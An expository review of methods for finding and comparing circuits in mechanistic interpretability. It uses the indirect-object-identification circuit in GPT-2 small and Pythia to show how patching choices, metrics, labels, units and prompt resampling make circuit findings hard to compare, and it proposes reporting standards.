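# Comparing and accumulating circuit findings in mechanistic interpretability

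## What a circuit is and why findings about circuits do not add up

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how the computation inside a trained neural network produces its behaviour. Training sets the network's weights automatically, so nobody writes the resulting program, and researchers have to recover it afterwards. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

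The typical result in mechanistic interpretability is a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computational graph that its discoverers say produces one particular behaviour. Researchers have published circuits for copying repeated text, comparing years, making verbs agree with their subjects and choosing the right name to finish a sentence, but they have no agreed way to compare two circuits. Much of the difficulty starts with the choices researchers make in producing a single finding.

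### The transformer as a graph

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Inside the network each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Rai and colleagues write the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ as

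$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h$ is the running vector, called the residual stream, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $f$ is the output of its MLP block. The MLP block is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. From the stream at the current position a head computes a query, and from the current and each earlier position a key and a value. The fit between query and key decides how much weight that position gets, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

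$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Researchers say that a head "attends to" a word when this weight is large. They can study where a head attends separately from what it copies from there. A head's label gives its layer and number, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

Every component only adds to the stream, so a later component reads the sum of what the earlier ones wrote. This lets researchers draw the network as a graph, in which the nodes are the components (heads and MLP blocks) and an edge is the path by which one component reads another's output. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. A circuit keeps some of these nodes or edges and drops the rest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition depends on the method, so drawing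 the graph, selecting edges or scoring the result differently gives a different circuit.

### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

Researchers can guess what an attention head does from where it attends, then test the guess by interfering with the computation. Their main tool is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs that differ only in the property being studied. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right continuation becomes "John". The test takes three runs.

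1. Run the network on the original, or clean, prompt and store the activation of every component.
2. Run it on the altered, or corrupt, prompt and store the activations again.
3. Run it once more on one of the two prompts, overwrite a single component's activation with the value from the other prompt, let everything downstream recompute, and measure how far the output moves.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Putting a corrupt value into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Putting a clean value into a corrupt run (denoising) tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. A component can pass one test and fail the other, for instance when a second component does the same job.

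To test a whole circuit, researchers use ablation. They remove the contribution of a component or an edge and see what the network can still do. They can set the contribution to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zeroing in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the study behind the best-known circuit in a language model, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used averages over prompts with three unrelated names. Ordinary prompts all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice.

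A circuit is faithful to the degree that it reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Wang and colleagues write $F(M)$ for the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ for the circuit's, and report the gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, test faithfulness somewhat differently. They keep edges where Wang and colleagues keep heads at particular positions, fill the discarded edges with activations from the altered prompt, and measure the share of performance that survives. Two circuits can therefore both be called "80% faithful" on the basis of different tests.

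### The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The sentence about John and Mary is an example of indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

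Their interpretation of the circuit is a human-readable algorithm with three steps: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen paths to a chosen receiver. This separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads.

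At the output end, Wang and colleagues found three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. From the last position, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" (average weight 0.59) and copy what they attend to. To test the copying separately, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by the matrices that determine a head's output, and checked whether the name was among the top five logits. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, and less than 20% for an average head. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that these heads make confident mistakes less likely.

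Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject), 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, come one step earlier in the circuit. They attend from the last position to the second "John" and change the queries of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". The four heads transmit two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid, and the position signal had the larger effect.

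The information that "John" is a repeat comes from duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and from induction heads working with previous token heads. An induction head normally continues repeated text by raising the logit of B after a sequence A B … A. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with the tokens "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D". A previous token head has stored, at "urs", the information that the preceding token was "D". At the second "D", the induction head finds the position where this information is stored and promotes "urs" as the next token. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads' output instead gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not investigate how.

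Wang and colleagues found the seventh class by accident. They ablated all three name movers, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. They selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers.

The full circuit has 26 heads. That is 18% of the model's heads but, by the paper's count, only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position, so a circuit's apparent size depends heavily on the unit. With everything else ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. The paper also tested a prediction based on the circuit. If the mechanism detects repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should make the model prefer the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" raised the rate at which it did so from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one that mentioned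 "John" again had no such effect.

The evidence is uneven, though. The copying by name movers has strong support, but Wang and colleagues say they left out checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They also did not intervene on MLP blocks when building the circuit, although ablating all the MLP blocks after the first layer destroys the behaviour. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful to the model than the full circuit, with a gap of 0.1 against 0.46. The full circuit also failed the hardest test of completeness, which checks whether circuit and model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. It passed when heads were removed at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of 3.09, nearly the whole of the original 3.56.

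### Automated discovery and the hope of universality

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time, so researchers have automated the search. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the full graph and patches one edge at a time. It measures the change in the output and deletes the edge if the change is below a threshold. The resulting circuit depends on the threshold and on the measure of change.

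Attribution methods avoid a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, so it can score the whole graph in a fixed number of passes. Tigges and colleagues chose a later version, EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, because it gives more faithful circuits with fewer edges. They took the highest-scoring edges until the circuit reached at least 80% of the model's performance. The scores are estimates, and slower methods that patch each edge remain more accurate.

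Circuits have become easy to produce, which would help findings accumulate if similar circuits recurred across networks. Olah and colleagues, whose 2020 "Circuits" programme started this line of research, proposed in their universality hypothesis that analogous features (human-readable properties that a network encodes) and circuits form in different networks. Rai and colleagues explain that if the hypothesis is true, what one learns from a toy model carries over to large models that nobody has examined; otherwise, every model and every task needs its own investigation. Wang and colleagues expressed a similar idea when they compared their work on one small model to the study of model organisms in biology.

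### The same task in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues tested this hope on Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI with 154 saved checkpoints for each model. They reverse-engineered the IOI circuit in the 160-million-parameter model, Pythia-160m, at the end of training, and then measured whether the same description fitted earlier checkpoints and models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

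Name movers copy the right name, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, and induction heads pass information to the S-inhibition heads. For each of these three stages, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of the heads they could classify by the effect of all heads that could act there. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% at the output stage. They stayed level through training even as individual heads changed roles. Head 4.6, for example, began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is stable while its parts change. But a share just over 50% leaves almost half of a stage's effect with heads that fit none of the known classes.

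The two accounts also differ, in their methods and in their results.

| | Wang and colleagues | Tigges and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160m, with checks on larger versions |
| Altered prompt | three unrelated names | the other name becomes the right answer |
| Search | path patching by hand | EAP-IG, then path patching |
| Performance the circuit keeps | 87% | at least 80%, fixed in advance |
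| Duplicate token heads | present | absent in Pythia-160m, present in larger versions |
| Suppressing heads at the output | lower the right name | lower the wrong name |

The last row is awkward because the same operation may help in one network and hurt in the other. Tigges and colleagues call the suppressing heads copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of a token that has already appeared and that the network is about to predict. In GPT-2 small this works against the right answer. In Pythia both names are already likely by the time these heads act, and the heads suppress the more frequent one, "John". *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) also found a suppressing head in Pythia that contributes substantially to the right answer late in training, so the result does not depend on one study.

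In a later experiment, Xu (2026, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*) selected heads in the one-billion-parameter Pythia by their attention patterns and ablated each group. Ablating the previous token heads lowered the share of prompts on which the right name ranked first by 82 percentage points, from 90.4%. The same ablation did not harm the model's ability to compare years, so it had not simply broken the network. Ablating the five heads that looked most like name movers raised performance by 7 points, and Xu concludes that these heads merely correlate with the behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with an output stage in which name movers and copy suppression heads account for over 70% of the effect, but the two studies measured different things, and a network with backup heads can lose an important component without much visible damage. Xu also found that ablating name movers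 and S-inhibition heads together lowered performance by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name.

Papers disagree even about how well GPT-2 small performs the task. Wang and colleagues report that it prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, Xu reports 57%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Xu chose words that form single tokens in the vocabularies of three other models, which might account for part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a circuit for a task that the model performs almost perfectly hardly explains the same thing as a circuit for one that it performs slightly better than chance.

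### Four questions about two findings

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) write in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* that discovered circuits often remain "isolated experimental artefacts" because the field has no shared formal representation of what circuits compute, how they relate, or when two findings are evidence for the same mechanism. They address this by expressing circuits as logical rules.

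Others made related complaints the same year. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that mechanistic interpretability "remains largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. They think this is natural because meaning is hard to treat mathematically. *Position* (2026) is harsher and calls most of the work fundamentally descriptive because it neglects how training produced the structures it finds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* a growing demand for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

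For someone who holds the GPT-2 and the Pythia findings, the problem comes apart into four questions.

1. What does each circuit compute? Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate the causal relevance of a component from its causal role, and both from the organisation of the whole. Ablation establishes relevance: the behaviour changes when the head is gone. Several accounts of what the head does may predict that same change, and to choose among them one needs experiments on which they disagree, such as the copying test for name movers.

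2. How do the two circuits relate? Head 9.6 in one network has no natural partner in the other, because separate training runs give the numbers no common meaning. One can match heads by type, by effect on the output or by place in the algorithm. For the suppressing heads, type says they correspond and effect says they are opposites.

3. Do they support the same mechanism? "Discard the repeated name and output the other" fits both networks, but it would fit almost any network that gets the answer right, since it does little more than restate the task. "Duplicate token heads inform the S-inhibition heads" says a good deal more, and it holds in GPT-2 small and fails in Pythia-160m. There is also the difficulty of non-identifiability: several different explanations of a single network can meet all the criteria for accepting one, so two accepted explanations may differ, or agree, because of which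 one each team happened to find.

4. What may a third researcher build on? Suppose the next model is OLMo 1B, which has about one billion parameters, several times as many as GPT-2 small or Pythia-160m, and different training data. The two earlier circuits suggest looking for both name movers and S-inhibition heads. Xu did look, and found that ablating five S-inhibition heads cost 32 points, against 17 for five name movers, and that ablating random heads from the same layers as the name movers already cost about 10. In OLMoE, a related model that routes each token through a few of its many expert sub-networks, the name movers cost 18 points and the S-inhibition heads none, although removing the latter cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The earlier findings were useful as a list of suspects. They gave no indication of which suspect would matter most, or on which measure.

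## Stating a circuit finding so that another can be compared with it

Which heads seem to matter depends partly on how someone looked for them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) writes the settings of a circuit search as a tuple:

$$s = (o, a, d, m, \tau, P, r, g)$$

Here $o$ is the objective of the search, $a$ the ablation, $d$ the distribution of altered inputs, $m$ the metric, $\tau$ the size threshold, $P$ the version of the prompt, $r$ the random seed and $g$ the granularity (for example, whole heads or something finer). The search returns $C(s)$, a set of edges that depends on all eight. The study uses ordinary values, each taken from a published implementation.

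Researchers also choose how to report a circuit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) points out that some publish a compact circuit that just preserves the prediction, while others publish a broader graph that keeps the surrounding routing. Some draw an attention head as a single node, and others give its queries and keys separate nodes, which changes the list of edges even though the network is the same. In the IOI task, swapping the two names can make different heads look necessary than altering the sentence template does. The model's behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether such a difference comes from the mechanism or from what each alteration leaves unchanged.

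For a circuit finding to be comparable with others, its report needs to include the model and checkpoint, the role the discoverers give each part, and how much they claim to have shown. It also needs to specify how the search was done, including the input distribution, the altered inputs, the unit of description, the ablation, the metric, and the threshold.

### The IOI finding, entry by entry

For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the paper by Wang and colleagues supplies most of these.

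| Entry | What the paper states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | GPT-2 small | whether a second training run would give the same circuit |
| Input distribution | 15 templates, 100 English first names, 20 common words for places and objects, every word one token long | natural sentences, longer names, three or more people |
| Altered inputs | the same templates with three unrelated names | whether swapping the two names would pick out the same heads |
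| Unit | an attention head at a token position | MLP blocks, layer norms and embeddings |
| Ablation | average output over altered inputs from the same template | the circuit's score under other ablations |
| Metric | logit difference, averaged over prompts | how far the 87% varies between samples |
| Threshold | a 2% effect for backup heads, chosen "arbitrarily" | a fixed cut-off for the other classes |
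| Roles | seven classes of head, with a copying test for name movers | checks on the weights of duplicate token and induction heads |
| Strength | the circuit does "the bulk" of the task | whether another set of heads would do as well |

The finding is narrower than the phrase "the IOI circuit" suggests. It concerns 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, tested on two-name sentences from 15 templates. The model keeps 87% of its average logit difference when every other head outputs its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names.

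The roles need their own statement because the evidence for them is uneven. For example, only four of the eight backup name movers behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and head 11.2 prefers the first "John" and copies that. The last, 9.7, attends to the second "John", and it copies the name according to the main text but writes against it according to the appendix. Someone who read only the label would look for eight heads of one kind in the next model.

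The metric entry should contain a formula, because researchers reuse names. With $F$ again the average logit difference, Wang and colleagues call the circuit complete if

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every set $K$ of heads that one removes from both. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), completeness is the share of the target word's probability that survives when one ablates the circuit, so a score of 0.2 means a fivefold fall. This is close to a single case of the older definition, the one in which $K$ is the whole circuit. A circuit could do well on it and still fail for some smaller $K$. Low numbers are good on both measures, which makes them all the easier to confuse.

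The IOI paper is a favourable case because Wang and colleagues name many of the gaps in the right-hand column themselves. Papers often give little detail in the entries for the threshold and the strength of the claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) asks researchers to justify settings such as the threshold and to report how much the circuit changes when they resample the inputs. An audit addresses the strength of the claim.

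### What ten papers, and then thirty, left unsaid

Lin and Liu published the audit in May 2026 in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experimental result to support a causal claim. They list three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric captures the property of interest.

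A single coder judged ten hand-picked papers on four dimensions. The papers came from four strands of work: circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into learned features), causal abstraction, and probing (training a classifier to read information from activations). Two coders then independently applied the same scheme to 30 papers. The last column gives their agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

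| Dimension | Result for the ten papers | κ on the 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| A. Does the abstract make a causal claim, and on what basis? | 8 implicitly, 2 explicitly without a basis | 0.56 |
| B. Does the main text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a section of their own, 6 in part, 4 not at all | 0.26 |
| C. Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? | 0 fully, 3 with a sensitivity analysis, 7 not at all | 0.52 |
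| D. Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no | 0.43 |

Of the 30 papers, 19 failed on dimension D when Lin and Liu settled disagreements in the paper's favour, and 26 failed when they settled them against it. The two papers that passed are both critiques of method. By the stricter rule for counting failures, all six papers on sparse autoencoders failed, but only two of the seven on activation patching did, where researchers have published warnings about misleading patches. None of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions.

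That last result is weaker than it looks, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts, strands, venues and years, so they could not check whether a paper contained such a section. The count of zero out of ten is better evidence because the coder searched the main text, but it comes from one person reading a hand-picked sample. An additional coding of the 30 papers agreed with the settled codes barely better than chance on dimension B (κ = 0.08). Lin and Liu say that the exact counts depend on the coding rules and do not offer them as estimates for the whole field. The evidence supports a modest finding that in ten prominent papers, a reader who wants to know what the causal claim rests on has to piece it together.

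They misdescribe the IOI paper. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, but the circuit has 26. They also write that the paper never addressed the worry about parallel pathways, which is the reason for its completeness criterion.

### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu sum up their complaint as "validation is not identification". A toy case from the IOI paper illustrates this. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, running in parallel, and the model gives the right answer if either of them does. One team finds $C_1$, ablates everything else and sees full performance. Another team does the same with $C_2$. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, yet they share no parts. Each team has validated its circuit by showing that it can perform the task. To identify it as the mechanism, a team would also need to know that nothing else in the model performs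 the task, which no faithfulness score can establish.

The completeness test can detect a second pathway, $C_2$, that the proposed circuit $C_1$ leaves out. Removing $C_1$ from both the circuit and the model leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model can still use $C_2$, so there is a large gap between their performance. The real IOI circuit showed gaps of this kind under the hardest version of the test. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for evidence against their claim and found some, so Lin and Liu seem too harsh in coding the paper as having no falsifiability test. Lin and Liu make a better point when they say that readers of the abstract could not tell that the claim depends on the absence of other pathways.

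They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Makelov and colleagues patched a direction in a model's activations that appeared to be the right one for a known feature, and got the expected change in behaviour. Activating a direction at right angles to it, in the same subspace, produced the same change, so the effect, though real, did not identify the first direction as the one that carried the feature.

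Lin and Liu propose a norm from econometrics, where economists still argue about causes but expect each other to state what a causal claim assumes. An author would state in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, and number the assumptions in a section of the main text. Each assumption would come with a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of the finding that would count against it. The author would also discuss how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. For IOI, the list would contain the three assumptions about patching, with the failed completeness test beside the first.

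Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) share this concern in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, and want guidelines to set minimal requirements without serving as a checklist of correctness. Their precedent is MIAME, a standard that specifies what biologists must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and compare it. A reporting standard of this kind is closer to what comparing circuits requires. A list of assumptions helps a reader judge one claim, but two claims can be compared only if both report the same items.

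### Six principles for getting from a result to a mechanism

Even a complete entry for "role" can go beyond what the experiments support. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues set out five principles for mechanistic inference, plus a zeroth, on measurement, that affects all the others. They drew the principles partly from the history of neuroscience, and each one rules out a tempting inference.

- P0: what researchers observe depends on how they measure it. They cannot go straight from "the method returned this" to "the network contains this".
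- P1: the object of explanation is itself a hypothesis. A search over heads that finds some heads does not show that the behaviour is organised in heads. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still decode task variables after excluding the individually selective neurons.
- P2: a network may represent information that it does not use. A successful probe shows that the information is available, and one has to change it and watch what happens downstream to learn more.
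- P3: causal relevance differs from causal role, so a successful ablation does not settle what a component computes.
- P4: a list of parts with their roles is not yet an organisation. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere's motor planning area in mice, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover by the end of the delay. The contrast revealed that the two halves are partly redundant and can restore each other.
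- P5: the level at which a study began may not be the one that holds up elsewhere. Heads can change between checkpoints while the algorithm stays the same, and then the algorithm is the better thing to compare.

P3 concerns the unexamined inference behind a role label. Hu and colleagues use zebra finches to illustrate how this inference can fail. Suddenly silencing a song region disrupts singing, but birds recover after a permanent lesion to the same region, so the sudden silencing must have disrupted other circuits too. Transformers also compensate when a head is removed, as the backup name movers did, and the amount of compensation varies with the input. The measured effect therefore combines the head's own contribution with the response of later components.

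The IOI paper contains a good example of the step from relevance to role. Ablating the S-inhibition heads removes both of their signals at once, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one kind of information was intact while the other was wrong, and patched the heads' output from each set. The resulting logit difference was close to

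$$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

where $S_{pos}$ is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and $S_{tok}$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the information about the name is intact, unrelated or inverted. The mean error was 7% of the original logit difference. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name.

The same method worked one step earlier in the circuit. When they patched the duplicate token and induction heads with altered position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the names and kept the positions, it fell by less than 8% of that drop. This result supports a claim about the heads' role, and another team can repeat the experiment in another model.

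### Role labels without agreed tests

Most labels in circuit papers, such as "name mover", have no such experiment attached. For Wang and colleagues, a name mover affects the logits directly, attends to names and passes a copying test. Xu picked name movers in a larger Pythia model by their attention patterns, and ablating them improved performance. The shared label makes it easy to miss that the two models may differ, or that the two tests may pick out different kinds of head.

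The Mechanistic Validity website's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit objects that the label "name mover" implies a richer function than the evidence supports, since a head that copies names in these templates may not move names in general. The label may also be too narrow, because it describes only what these heads do when the token to copy is a name. On repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no names, Wang and colleagues found that most of the regular and backup name movers still promote the next token, and the negative ones suppress it.

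Induction heads are better established, but their definition still varies. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined them by their behaviour on repeated sequences, because the weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues followed that definition and tested whether a head attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence, and whether it raises that token's logit. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used attention alone. They repeated a string of 50 random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

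Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with function-vector heads. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers can extract it from certain heads and add it back into the model to make the model perform the task. To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt gave the model example pairs with shuffled answers, replaced the head's output with its average output on correctly paired examples, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

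Induction heads and function-vector heads can look like separate populations or related ones, depending on whether a study reports only its top heads or reports the scores. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models the two sets had no head in common, and in the other five they shared 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models the function-vector heads stood at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads stood about as high on the function-vector score.

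The correlation between induction and function-vector scores had misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, the models got worse at learning a task from ten examples in the prompt. But in models above one billion parameters, ablating only the top induction heads that did not also score high as function-vector heads did about as much damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads that were not top induction heads still made the models much worse at the task.

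Researchers had also used the name "in-context learning" for different measures. Earlier work measured it as the difference in the model's prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Induction heads generally matter more for that difference, while function-vector heads matter more for accuracy on tasks with examples. Yin and Steinhardt think the use of different measures accounts for much of the apparent contradiction between their result and previous ones.

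A label can also go out of date. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that these heads switch from a simple mechanism to a better one, but they also consider that a head may do both jobs and merely spread its attention more widely. Either way, two teams that studied the same head at different checkpoints could correctly give it different labels.

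*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a third name, "symbolic induction heads", and notes that their output can be thought of as function vectors. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports heads that attend like induction heads on prompts with examples but not on repeated random tokens, so the choice of test input can decide the label. A claim that can be compared with others would give the test, the inputs and the score, and treat the label as shorthand for them.

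### Heads, learned features and neurons

Two circuits can describe the same model and have no parts in common because they are built from different units. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the same model using 589,824 features, 49,152 per layer. These features come from cross-layer transcoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express the work of the MLP blocks as sparse features. The IOI circuit consists of heads, so it would share no nodes with a circuit made of these features even if both were correct. A structural overlap of zero would therefore not indicate whether the two circuits agree.

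Learned features are also difficult to compare because they depend on the dictionary as well as the model. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were absent from a smaller one. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features were unstable across independently trained dictionaries, although the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. If that holds generally, naming "feature 20,117" in a claim is useful only if the dictionary is provided too, and two teams with different dictionaries should compare subspaces rather than individual features.

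In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay that might offer a way to describe circuits without dictionaries. It argues that most neurons, the individual units inside MLP blocks, have one main function, whereas many researchers had believed that neurons mix unrelated concepts. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that, in a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% or so of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function and roughly 7% have two related ones. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that this was not a significant update to the big picture and that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also worries that a complete picture will be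 hard to guarantee, since a neuron may do something different in combination with others. If Cammarata is right, a shared vocabulary becomes easier to build for a single checkpoint, because everyone who studies it has the same neurons and could compare two neuron-level circuits neuron by neuron. Separately trained models would still have no common numbering, and attention heads would still need their own labels. Nanda's objection about definitions would also apply to any such vocabulary. The newsletter thezvi quotes Cammarata's advice to treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with grouped meanings, but two auditors who group meanings differently will write different entries for the same neuron.

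## Measuring how much a circuit varies before comparing it

When one team redraws its prompts and repeats its search for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits have an average overlap of 0.67, according to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Suppose two teams search for this circuit, fill in every entry of the report identically, and get circuits that share two-thirds of their edges. That is about as much overlap as one team gets by repeating its own search, so the difference between the two teams' circuits is not evidence that they found different mechanisms.

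A second extraction of a circuit can differ from the first because it uses a different sample of prompts, and using more prompts reduces that difference. It can also differ because the researchers chose another ablation, metric or threshold. Agreeing on a method removes this difference, but the method may still be wrong. Finally, the network may have several valid explanations, and more than one may remain even with more data and a common method.

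### Resampling the prompts

A circuit search starts from the effect of one edge $e$ on one prompt $x$ with its altered version $x'$:

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $M_e(x)$ is the edge's value on prompt $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ is the output measure when the network runs on $x$ with that edge set to $m$. The search averages $S$ over the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

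Méloux, Portet and Peyrard computed these effects exactly in GPT-2 small by patching every edge on every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. The standard deviation was often larger than the mean when the effects were estimated with EAP's gradient method. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. But the search then applies a cut-off, and any edge whose average is within about 10% of the cut-off may be included in the circuit in one run and excluded in the next.

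They drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and ran the EAP-IG search on each. The first number in each cell below is the average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits, where 1 means identical. The second is the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Model | IOI | Subject–verb agreement | Comparing years |
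|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 / 0.11 | 1.00 / 0.08 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.42 / 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.33 / 0.21 |

They tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average overlap of at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples to be called stable. Only one of these eight cases meets that minimum.

The Llama results for IOI are weak evidence that circuits are harder to pin down in larger models. The outputs of those circuits differ from the model's on two-thirds of the prompts, so the circuits are poor explanations of the model. They are also so small that minor changes greatly reduce their overlap. In a comparison of seven search settings on the Instruct model, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 5/7, or 0.71. The circuits for comparing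 years are better evidence, because they match the model on about 80% of prompts and still overlap by only 0.33 to 0.42.

The resampling method also affects how much circuits vary. Averaged over models and tasks, bootstrapped circuits overlapped by 0.56, while circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped by 0.79 and circuits from paraphrased prompts by 0.80. This is surprising, since one would expect new prompts to change a circuit at least as much as resampled old ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard take this to mean that the general mechanism is more stable under rewording than individual edges are under sampling noise. A bootstrap sample also leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so the search uses fewer distinct prompts, but that hardly explains why the circuit error for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 with bootstrapping and 0.15 with new datasets. Until someone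 explains this gap, an overlap of 0.8 means little unless researchers also report how they resampled.

### Changing the method

The choice of search settings can change nearly the whole circuit, even when the prompts stay the same. On a year-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of the seven settings produced circuits with errors of 0.19 or 0.20, but the overlap of these circuits with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1.0. The errors alone give a reader no reason to prefer one of the six circuits or to suspect that they differ.

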